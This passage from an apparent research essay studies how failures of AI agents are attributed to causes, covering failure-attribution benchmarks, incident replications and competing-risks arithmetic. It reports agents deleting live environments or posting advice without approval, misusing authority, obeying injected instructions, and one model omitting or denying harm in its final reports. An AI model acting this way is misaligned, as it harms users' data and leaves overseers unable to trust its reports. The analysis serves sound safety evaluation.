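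Methods published in 2026 do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses among the steps. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked an entry in it, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The map connected the three steps and pointed to the oversight. Removing the links between errors while keeping the same candidate steps lowered exact-step accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%.

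In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) work backwards from the final output. They follow handoffs between agents and distinctive values that recur in the record, and show the model mainly the steps these connect. They also reran ten earlier methods under the same setup, and their own method found the exact step most often. The table gives each paper's best overall figures.

| Test | Runs | Right agent | Exact step |
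|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Zhang and colleagues | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Luo and colleagues | 184 | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA, Luo and colleagues | 1,140 | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues | 300 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The first row slightly understates the starting point because Zhang and colleagues weighted short and long runs equally, while the later papers pool all runs, most of which are short. Luo's and Deng's teams also used different underlying models, so their scores do not show which method is better.

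Run length remains the main obstacle. LongRCA's runs average 156 steps, and Deng and colleagues' accuracy falls to 17.2% on Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps. A newer model alone does not solve this. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole record at once, it found the exact step in 39.7% of the short runs but only 3.4% of the long ones (2 of 58).

In and colleagues blame the benchmarks for the low early scores, since a reasonable answer counts as wrong if it differs from the single official label. They ran each model repeatedly, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared that ranking with one based on their experts' votes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-built system, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. Single labels probably make the models look worse. But scores on Who&When have risen steeply while its labels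 stayed the same, so weak methods and models must have caused much of the early result.

The high scores on Who&When Pro should be treated with more caution. Its creators cause each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run resume, so they know where the error is. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that this method leaves traces. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step's reasoning separately, so it cannot check a claim against anything else in the run. The classifier still found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another.

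In the first of those systems, the recorded reasoning almost always stops at the inserted error. Xu and Gao trained models on the benchmark's labels, and these models scored at least 99.7%. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, while models without this training lost at most 9 points. Jin and colleagues' trained method scores 91.4% on Who&When Pro but 45.4% and 33.3% on the two parts of Who&When. Similar traces may explain some of that gap, although Jin and colleagues also trained the method on other Who&When Pro runs.

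Even correctly identifying the step where a run failed does not establish the class of failure, which is needed to calculate error shares. On Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues' method named the right class in only 34% to 41% of runs, depending on the model. Totals can be more reliable than individual labels if mistakes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues' three methods all correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures, despite getting many individual runs wrong. But identifying that agent is easier than estimating its share of failures. Before using automatic labels to measure a shift, an evaluator should hand-check samples from before and after the fix to see whether the tool's mistakes have changed.

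### "Human error" as a disputed label

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour outage hit Amazon's cloud business, AWS. TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people, who said Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment. One of them said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called the cause "user error, not AI error".

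The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's wording suggests, because the newspaper's sources also blamed permissions. They said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, but that the tools' output didn't go through the usual approval. Amazon's explanation fits the rule of choosing the cause that is easiest to fix, since access controls are easy to tighten. Under the rule of choosing the cause nearest the agent's decision, the same outage is a model error, because Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon's term "user error" also covers both operator and configuration errors. The engineers who let the agent work unsupervised made an operator error, if anyone did, while those who set its permissions made a configuration error.

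Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, thinks that looking for the person who gave an agent too much authority misses the problem. People authorise a task, software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. Amazon's engineers authorised help with coding, but nobody authorised the agent to judge that deleting a live environment was the right repair. A person may approve 47 individually reasonable operations without approving their combined result. This is a good reason to distrust the last-event rule when the last event is a click on "approve", but an analyst counting failures must still assign the outage to a class.

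Meta's dispute concerns a person who acted on an agent's advice. Futurism, citing The Information and The Verge, reported that in March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's question on a company forum. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

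A Meta spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, that a disclaimer identified it as a bot, and that further checks by the engineer who acted on the answer would have prevented the incident. If the claim about further checks is true, the engineer's action was a decisive mistake under the test Zhang and colleagues use, because correcting it would have prevented the incident. But an accurate answer from the agent would have prevented it too, so the earliest decisive mistake was the agent's. Meta's account instead follows the last-event rule. Both companies also have an interest in blaming people for failures involving their own AI systems, and Amazon's critics were anonymous, so neither side's choice of cause is strong evidence.

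In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which operators had to act on confusing information from automated systems.

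Operators do sometimes make the decisive mistake, and assuming otherwise would replace one bias with another. One example is the remote worker in Michigan who gave the wrong answer to a Waymo's query about a school bus. Meta's engineer knew that the advice came from a bot and could have checked it. The developer in the invented case had less information if the approval screen showed only a command and a database name. To apply Elish's argument fairly, an investigator has to establish what the operator could see, how much time the operator had, and whether the operator could have stopped the action.

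Blaming the wrong cause also distorts any later estimate of a shift in risk. In the earlier example, analysts attributed 60 failures in 1,000 tasks to the operator and 40 to the model. If 20 of the 60 were really design faults, they will continue after the company removes the operator and changes nothing else. The analysts will then count 60 failures outside the operator class, up from 40, and calculate a replacement fraction of 0.33, although none of the failures is new. Blaming the model for operator errors has the opposite effect and makes automation look better than it is. If 10 of the 40 supposed model errors were really the operator's, they disappear when the operator is removed, and the model seems to have improved.

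## Testing a blamed cause by removing it

In the hypothetical deletion, applying the rules to the same log gave four different causes. An engineer can test how much each suspected cause mattered by rebuilding the situation, removing only that cause, and counting how often the agent still deletes the database.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone labelling a finished transcript cannot tell whether an event caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. They think anyone who blames an event in an agent's history should restore the agent to that point, change only that event and let the agent continue.

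*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests blamed steps in teams of agents by rewriting them. A language model reads the log and suggests a faulty step, the tool rewrites the instruction or plan at that step, and the system runs on from there. The suggestion is supported if the run now succeeds, and refuted if it still fails although the agents carried out the edit. This test supported or refuted 30% to 60% of the suggestions and left the rest undecided. Even a successful run is imperfect evidence, because the rewritten instruction can contain help that the agents didn't have in the original run.

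Restoring a run exactly is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states partway through runs in a test environment whose tools fail at random, then restored five copies of each. With a tool failure rate of 20%, the copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. An experimenter who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. But the final grade never changed and the test didn't use a language model, so we don't know how often such an omission would lead someone to blame the wrong cause.

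### A news report as a causal claim

Outsiders usually cannot restore a run that made the news, because only the company has its logs. The preprint *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds such incidents from public reports. In its system, ROGUE-AI, language-model agents find the reports, check each one against the most detailed source they can open, and build the tests. A model from a different vendor reviews each build. Ordinary code then inspects what the run left behind to decide whether harm occurred, because agents' own reports are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

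Wang and colleagues treat a report as a claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard, an action by the agent, and the resulting harm. Their main example is the Replit deletion of July 2025, which happened during a code freeze, when the user had told the agent to change nothing without permission. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search in a demo application. The hazard is a database shared by the live site and the project's tests, which recreate one of its tables each time they run. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair (the action) therefore wipes 1,206 live records (the harm).

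The matched control is a second copy of the project whose tests create their tables in a temporary database. The agent gets the same task under the same code freeze, and running the tests is just as tempting, but it does no damage. The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two harm rates:

effect = Pr(harm | do(hazard present)) − Pr(harm | do(hazard absent)).

The "do" means the experimenter sets the hazard instead of observing it. If the effect is above zero, the report's claim is correct for that model.

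A rebuild has to meet five conditions before this difference can test the report.

| Condition | What it requires | How ROGUE-AI checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of behaving causes the harm when the hazard is present | A scripted reckless agent, and a model told to be reckless, try to cause it |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of behaving causes the harm in the control | The same reckless runs must end harmlessly there |
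| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no more pressure than the report describes | A reviewing model walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for missing details | Each element must match a sentence in the report |

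A rebuild that fails the natural-path or fidelity condition can still give a sound estimate, but of a different hazard from the one in the report.

If harm can occur only when the hazard is present, a control without the hazard will almost certainly have a low harm rate. For example, if the tests cannot touch the live database, even a careless agent can run them safely. A rate near zero therefore confirms that the builders removed the hazard properly, but it is little evidence that agents behave carefully without one. A model's harm rate with the hazard present is more informative.

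In the Replit rebuild, agents wiped records in about half of the runs with the hazard present, pooled over five models, and in none of the 15 control runs. The rate differed widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna, one of OpenAI's models, wiped nothing in 60 repeated runs with the hazard present. The shared database therefore causes some agents to delete records, but apparently not all.

### What the replications found

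Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents from 253 reports and ran five models three times each on every version. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard caused harm, compared with at most 1% of control runs. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it.

The researchers judge each replication by pooling results from the five models and applying Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided. Suppose 5 of 15 runs with the hazard cause harm and none of 15 control runs do. If the hazard made no difference, all five harmful runs would be in the hazard group only about 2% of the time. A 5% threshold applied to 108 replications would still produce up to about five false positives, so the researchers tighten it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure,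 which limits the expected share of positive findings that are false.

By this standard, 32 of the 108 replications support the report's claim. Another 23 produced some harm but too little to pass the test, two produced harm but had no control, and 51 produced none. The five models therefore reproduced the harm in 57 replications, or 53%, in the main runs. ROGUE-AI's published figure of 89% also counts a second stage, in which 23 of the remaining 51 produced harm with older or weaker models and 16 did so after the builders changed the test, for instance by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out.

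The controls have weaknesses too. In 73 replications, the researchers used a second control that also removes the cue (whatever made the harmful action attractive) and pooled its runs with those of the matched control. Pooling hardly changes the difference in rates, since both controls have harm rates near zero, but it makes the test easier to pass. If the blamed cause had no effect, a result of three harmful runs in 15 against none in 15 control runs would occur by chance 11% of the time, compared with 3% for none in 30 control runs. In seven replications, five of them supported, no control met the minimal-difference condition.

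Failing to reproduce an incident does not rule out the blamed cause. If 15 runs produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. In one rebuild of Amazon's disputed AWS outage, GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 repeated runs, and no model did so in a second rebuild that gave the agent cloud tools. These results do not settle the dispute, because reports of the outage describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the builders had to guess the context. For the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the researchers could rebuild only the early stage in which agents begin to coordinate.

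Three runs per model is a small sample. In one replication, where an agent edits a wiki without approval, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 3 main runs and 12 of 30 repeats. Results also depend on how the replications are built. When a second model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall rate of harm was nearly the same, but only 6 of the 11 had the same outcome in both versions on whether the incident repeated. The overall rate may therefore be more stable than the result for any one incident.

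### Where the remaining harm lies

Wang and colleagues label each incident with a root cause, choosing the one closest to the agent's decision when several fit. An "untrusted instruction" is text in a web page, email or document that the agent obeys as if its user had written it, as in prompt injection. "Unchecked authority" means the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a drastic step that should have required confirmation or been limited. An "untrusted component" is a malicious tool or package, or one that changed after the user approved it. The table gives the percentage of runs with harm when the hazard was present.

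| Replications | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0% | 7% | 9% | 28% | 22% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 32% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Untrusted component | 13 | 62% | 49% | 73% | 67% | 62% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 18% | 21% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| All with no attacker | 48 | 26% | 20% | 24% | 29% | 31% |
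| All with an attacker | 60 | 13% | 16% | 26% | 37% | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed no injected instructions in 138 runs but misused its authority in 29% of the runs that tested this, and the two GPT models show a similar pattern. The paper stresses that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, though the margin for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is one percentage point. Attackers overall did at least as much harm as ordinary hazards with three of the five models, because malicious components worked so well. Some of those components cause harm as soon as the agent calls them. In two supported replications, a rogue mail server copies every message, so the result depends more on the server than on the model's judgement.

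The table has no earlier measurement, so it cannot show whether vendors fixed prompt injection and the risk moved to authority and components. Two different histories could produce the same current figures for GPT-5.6-luna. Suppose an older version obeyed injected instructions in 50% of injection runs, against 7% now, and that users give it equal numbers of injection and authority tasks. If the older version also misused its authority in 32% of runs, as the current one does, the authority failure rate did not change and the replacement fraction is 0. If it did so in only 10%, authority failures rose by 22 percentage points while injection failures fell by 43, and the fraction is 0.51.

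Some evidence suggests that injection failures fell. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs of twelve well-known injection exploits. When eight of these exploits were rerun with missing product details restored, five succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini and at most four against each of the newer models. Testing whether other failures rose as injection failures fell would require running the older model on the authority and component tests as well.

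Auditing a newer model on the same tests comes closer to a comparison over time. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. The overall rate fell, but one class of failure could still have become more common. The comparison also excludes 30 replications in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

The percentages for each root cause also depend on which incidents the researchers rebuilt. Differences between individual replications account for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between root causes for only 18%. A cause's share of all failures depends even more on which cases are included, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found with ActBench, a collection of agent-safety tests. Replies from online services carried the malicious text in 84.9% of successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of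 the tests they could classify. The high share therefore doesn't by itself show that agents are especially vulnerable to such replies.

### Attackers in the catalogue

The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected raise the same problem. Of the 199 that met their criteria, 72 caused real-world harm. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products. Of those 89, 88 involved an adversary and 76 were prompt injections.

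These groups differ because people collected them for different reasons. Security researchers set out to demonstrate attacks, so the absence of ordinary accidents from their demonstrations is not evidence that accidents are rare. Real-world harm enters the catalogue only if somebody notices it and writes about it. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 of the 72 cases, and an owner soon notices a missing database. Data theft by prompt injection could go unnoticed and unreported. The 62 cases still show that agents cause real damage when nobody is attacking them, and that a test suite built only from demonstrated attacks would miss most of the reported damage.

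The share of catalogued incidents without an adversary rose from 21% in 2025 to 57% in the first ten months of 2026, but this does not show that one kind of incident replaced the other. Incidents without an adversary rose from 13 to 77, while those with one also rose, from 50 to 59. The catalogue does not record how many tasks agents carried out in either year. Growing use of agents, or growing press interest in their accidents, could produce the same figures.

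The catalogue also can't be used to tell whether risk has shifted between people and models, because an incident qualifies for replication only if an action the agent chose caused the harm. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Excluding such cases was reasonable, but an analyst would need them to find out whether operator error fell as agents spread.

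### Why the shares can exceed 100%

A matched control tests one cause at a time, and several causes of the same failure can each pass the test. Suppose a company has 100 database deletions to explain. Eighty needed both shared credentials, which let a test account reach live data, and a missing confirmation step. Ten needed only the shared credentials, and ten needed only the missing confirmation step. Separating the credentials would prevent 90 deletions, and adding a confirmation step would also prevent 90. Both figures are correct, and they add up to 180% of the deletions because the 80 that needed both causes are counted twice.

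Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades using the attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not occur without a given exposure. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that fractions calculated separately for each exposure usually add up to more than 100%, because removing any one of several jointly necessary causes prevents the case. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives the example of a global study that attributed 39.1% of oesophageal cancer deaths to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco, for a total of 115.8%.

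Statistical adjustment does not necessarily fix this. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) cites a study of a childhood brain tumour in which two risk factors together accounted for 79% of cases. After each factor was adjusted for the other, the separate figures were 56% and 52%, which add up to 108%.

Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failed agent task. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful runs and had the same model choose the first harmful step again, five times without edits and five times with each of several edits. These edits included removing the task's request for the step, adding a warning about the hazard, and repeating the user's rule. The researchers counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the number of harmful choices, the confidence intervals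 did not overlap, and a neutral note of the same length did not have the same effect. With five repeats of each version, only a drop from five harmful choices to none can meet this standard, so the method overlooks weaker causes.

Of the 208 harmful runs, 118 had at least one identified cause, and 62 of those had several. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 runs) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53 runs). Because runs with several causes are counted more than once, the counts for the seven causes add up to 207, or 175% of the 118 explained runs. Dividing by all 208 harmful runs instead gives 99.5%, which could be mistaken for a complete breakdown even though 90 runs have no identified cause.

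### Splitting the credit

An analyst who wants shares that add up to 100% can remove the causes one after another. Separating the credentials first prevents 90 deletions, and adding the confirmation step afterwards prevents the last 10. In the opposite order, the confirmation step prevents 90 and separating the credentials prevents 10. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. Here each cause accounts for (90 + 10) / 2 = 50 deletions.

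Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, describe the same averaging for risk factors in disease. They show that the contributions add up to the same total in any order, so the averaged contributions also add up to that total. Ten causes can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so in practice analysts average over a random sample of orders.

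*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the method to the steps of an agent's run. When a failure needs two bad steps, letting the agent redo either one can prevent it, so effects measured one step at a time add up to about 2 instead of 1. In an artificial model with two such steps and one irrelevant one, Shah's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which add up to about 0.89, close to the known total of 0.91. This confirms that the arithmetic works when the answer is known, but Shah did not check the method against real failures with known causes.

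A Shapley split is useful for dividing a fixed total, such as the cost of the deletions, between the team that manages credentials and the team that designed the approval screen. Causes that contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares add up to the total. The split does not predict what a fix will do. The table shows three ways in which 100 deletions could arise from two causes.

| How the deletions arise | Prevented by removing one cause | Prevented by removing both | Shapley share of each |
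|---|---|---|---|
| 80 need both causes, and 10 need each one alone | 90 | 100 | 50 |
| Either cause is enough for all 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 need only the first, and 50 only the second | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The split is 50 each in every row, but the first fix prevents 90, 0 or 50 deletions depending on the row. Rowe and colleagues, quoted by Mason and Tu, object that averages of this kind "do not represent realistic scenarios". A company makes its fixes in one particular order, and it needs to know what the next fix will prevent given those already in place.

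The split also depends on how many causes the analyst lists. Suppose all 100 deletions in the original example also required the agent to skip a check of the database's contents. Adding that cause to the list lowers the share assigned to the shared credentials from 50 to about 32, even though separating the credentials would still prevent 90 deletions.

Comparing Shapley shares before and after a fix can make an untouched class of failure appear to improve. Once the company separates the credentials, ten deletions remain, all due to the missing confirmation. The Shapley share of that cause has fallen from 50 to 10 although no one worked on it, and the replacement fraction is (10 − 50) / (50 − 0) = −0.8.

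Even the correct figure of 90 assumes that the company can remove the cause cleanly. Levine objects that an attributable fraction has no practical meaning until someone specifies the intervention, since persuading people to eat less and giving them liposuction would both reduce obesity but save different numbers of lives. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when they reproduced an attack in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to the tool's exact description and checked again at every call.

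## The arithmetic of removing one class

Even if a company removes one cause of failure and nothing else about its agent changes, the other classes' shares of failures rise (the share effect), and their counts can rise too (unmasking). An evaluator has to allow for both before concluding that the fix made something else worse.

### Shares after a class disappears

If class A makes up a share s_A of all failures and class B a share s_B, removing A and leaving every other failure in place gives B a new share of

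s_B / (1 − s_A).

If a class that makes up 20% of failures is removed and nothing else changes, a class that made up 24% rises to 0.24 / 0.80 = 30% of the remaining failures. Every remaining class's share grows by the same factor, here 1.25, so the ratios between them stay the same. If those ratios change after a fix, something besides this rescaling has happened.

The same formula can explain differences between two groups of failures. In *WORLDBENCH*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models as office agents that edit spreadsheets, documents and calendars in seven languages. They read 400 failed runs by hand and sorted them into six patterns. Editing a file that resembled the right one made up 27.1% of failures in English and 22.8% in other languages. This difference may not mean that agents are more easily distracted in English, because failures in other languages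 also included many more "locale mismatches", such as an American date order in an Italian document. The last two columns use the formula to remove locale mismatches from both groups.

| Pattern | English | Other languages | English, without locale mismatch | Other languages, without locale mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a similar file | 27.1% | 22.8% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| Reread files without acting | 21.4% | 17.5% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
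| Misused shell commands | 19.6% | 16.5% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Stopped too early | 14.9% | 12.7% | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| Sent a badly formed action | 10.2% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Locale mismatch | 6.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

The remaining shares are within one percentage point of each other, so nearly all of the apparent difference comes from a single class. Agents may still edit the wrong file more often per task in some languages than in others.

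### Unmasking in longer runs

Statisticians call causes of death "competing risks" because a person who dies of heart disease cannot later die of cancer. Failures that end an agent's run are competing risks too. The hazard of a failure class is the rate, measured here per step, at which runs still in progress fail in that way.

Let the hazards of A and B be a and b throughout a task of n steps. Runs fail at a combined rate of a + b, so a proportion e^(−(a + b)n) get through all n steps, where e is about 2.718. The others fail, and their failures divide between A and B in proportion to the two hazards. The chance that a run ends in B is therefore

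P(B) = b / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)n)).

*Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* gives the general formula, which allows the hazards to change over time. Setting a to zero removes A and leaves P(B) = 1 − e^(−bn). Andersen notes in an article on competing risks that the chance of failing from one cause depends on the hazards of all causes, so P(B) can rise even though b stays the same.

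Take hazards of 0.06 for A and 0.02 for B over 20 steps. About 60% of runs end in A, 20% end in B and 20% succeed. With A removed, 33% end in B and 67% succeed. Total failures fall from 80% to 33% although B has risen by 13 percentage points, and the replacement fraction is 13/60, or about 0.22. (Multiplying the chances one step at a time, instead of treating time as continuous, gives 61%, 20%, 33% and 0.21.)

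Unmasking adds no failed runs, so it cannot by itself raise the replacement fraction above 1. A fraction above 1 means something has also caused failures in runs that would have succeeded.

With the same two hazards, the fraction still depends heavily on the length of the task.

| Steps in the task | End in A before | End in B before | End in B after | Replacement fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
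| 5 | 25% | 8% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 60% | 20% | 33% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 74% | 25% | 63% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 75% | 25% | 86% | 0.82 |

A company that tests a fix on five-step tasks would find that other failures replace almost none of the ones it removed. With the same agent and the same fix, other failures would replace about half of them on 50-step tasks.

Counting B failures per step instead of per task can show whether unmasking explains a rise in B. In the 20-step example, the average run lasts 10 steps before the fix and 16.5 after it, while B occurs at 0.02 per step in both periods. B therefore rises per task but not per step, as expected under unmasking. This check works only if the rescued runs are no harder than the others.

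### When the rescued runs are harder

The calculation assumed independence, meaning that a run rescued from A would go on to fail in B at the same rate as any other run. Suppose instead that A mostly occurs where the work is difficult, and rescued runs fail in B at 0.06 per step. The data from before the fix would be the same, with 60% of runs ending in A and 20% in B, at the same steps. But after the fix, 50% of runs would end in B.

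| Hazard of B in rescued runs | End in B after the fix | Replacement fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.02 (independence) | 33% | 0.22 |
| 0.06 (harder runs) | 50% | 0.50 |
| Extremely high | Nearly 80% | Nearly 1 |

In the third row, the per-step rate of B also rises, from 0.02 to about 0.033. The fix only kept the difficult runs going for longer, but an evaluator could easily conclude that it had damaged the agent.

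Data on first failures cannot show which row is correct, however many runs the company collects. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* that any record of when subjects fail and from which cause exactly fits some model with independent risks. A good fit by such a model therefore does not confirm that the risks are independent.

Tsiatis illustrated the danger of assuming independence with two invented risks. For one set of values, 37% of animals facing only the first risk would reach age 10 (in arbitrary units), but a calculation that assumes independence gives 14%. The assumption overstates the remaining risk here, but understates it in the example of harder runs.

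Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, restate the result for a machine with two failure modes. They credit Peterson with bounds on what the data allow. In the 20-step example, the share of runs ending in B after the fix could be anywhere from 20%, if no rescued run goes on to fail in B, to 80%, if they all do. The replacement fraction could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.

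This problem has affected the debate over the American "war on cancer". Many people called the effort a failure because the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, deaths from cardiovascular disease fell dramatically. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) argued in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* that the causes of the two diseases are probably related, so the fall in heart deaths may partly explain the lack of progress against cancer. If people saved from heart disease are also more prone to cancer, they can keep the cancer death rate up even as treatment improves.

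In a working-paper version, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004) replaced the independence assumption with bounds and found that time until death from cancer had increased by about 10% for white men and 20% for white women. Kim (2023) re-examined the trends using a different method of calculating bounds and found different patterns. There may therefore have been an improvement that the raw rate doesn't show, but its size is less certain.

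### Signs of dependence in agent runs

Several findings suggest that independence between failures is a poor default assumption for agents. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) examined tools that repair software bugs. In one, OpenHands, failures while revising and checking a repair rose from 27% on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones. Fixing these failures would therefore save a disproportionate number of runs on hard tasks, where other failures may also be more likely.

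A task's length can affect the hazard from the start. *seqBench* (2025), a test of multi-step reasoning, found that a model was much more likely to make an error at step 5 of an 80-step problem than at step 5 of a 20-step one. A fixed, independent risk per step cannot produce this result. If A is common in long problems, the runs that continue because A was removed will have a higher hazard of B than the average run.

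Some failed runs contain a second fault that could have caused failure on its own. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs. In 34 of them, Claude recorded a second fault that contributed to the failure and was not caused by the first. Eight of these were faults in the software that runs the agents. If each second fault was enough to cause failure, repairing the first would have left at least 36% of the runs failing. The researchers compared Claude's annotations with human labels in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of these Claude placed the first fault within one step of the step humans had marked as decisive. They reported no human check of the second faults and did not rerun the agents with the first fault repaired.

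Replacement can also be smaller when one mistake causes others. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of the first mistakes in 1,122 runs but 35% of all 6,967 mistakes. Actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes, and the paper interprets most action mistakes as consequences of earlier ones. If so, better planning could reduce action mistakes as well. To measure this benefit correctly, an evaluator would need to record later mistakes as well as first ones and account for the dependence between them.

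### Data that can test the assumption

The most direct test is to repair A when it occurs and let the run continue. If A is a badly formed command, for instance, the experimenter corrects the command, restarts the agent from that point, and repeats this whenever A recurs. The proportion of rescued runs that end in B is the replacement fraction due to unmasking. In the 20-step example, about 22 of every 100 rescued runs would end in B under independence, and about 50 would if the rescued runs fail at the higher rate. A hundred rescued runs would normally be enough to distinguish the two cases.

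This option is rarely available in medicine. *Understanding competing risks* lists objections to reasoning about when each cause would have occurred on its own, including that nobody can observe those times. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* warns that treating deaths from one cause as the end of observation lets an analyst estimate the hazard of another, but does not answer a "what if?" question. With an agent, an experimenter can often observe what would have happened next. But the repair must do only what the planned fix will do, because a repair that also contains a hint would make the rescued runs look too safe.

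Evidence from repeated runs of the same task takes fewer resources to collect. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses such runs to separate tasks that are hard in general from individual runs that go wrong. The evaluator can select tasks on which the agent often fails through A, then examine the runs in which it avoided A. If these runs end in B unusually often, the tasks that removing A would affect are probably harder than average. This method does not detect dependence that arises within a single run, such as when an agent is confused by its own earlier output.

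*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses repeated runs to study a closely related problem. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explained agents' falling success on longer tasks by a constant hazard. Later analyses concluded that the hazard declines during a task. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Agents fail hard tasks early, so the runs still going are increasingly on easy tasks.

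Running each task twice can help show whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task succeeds in both of two independent runs 25% of the time, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest does so 50% of the time. Zhao applied this idea to public data on agents' performance and found evidence against a constant or falling average hazard for five leading models in one release, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. If the hazard of B rises within a task, removing A exposes more runs to the riskier later steps, so the constant-hazard example understates unmasking.

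Information about the tasks can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), by Heckman and Honoré, gives conditions under which measured characteristics make the dependence between risks identifiable in two standard families of models. For agents, these characteristics might include task length or the number of files involved. The result holds only if the chosen model is right, so continuing repaired runs is the stronger test.

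### Step limits in WorldBench

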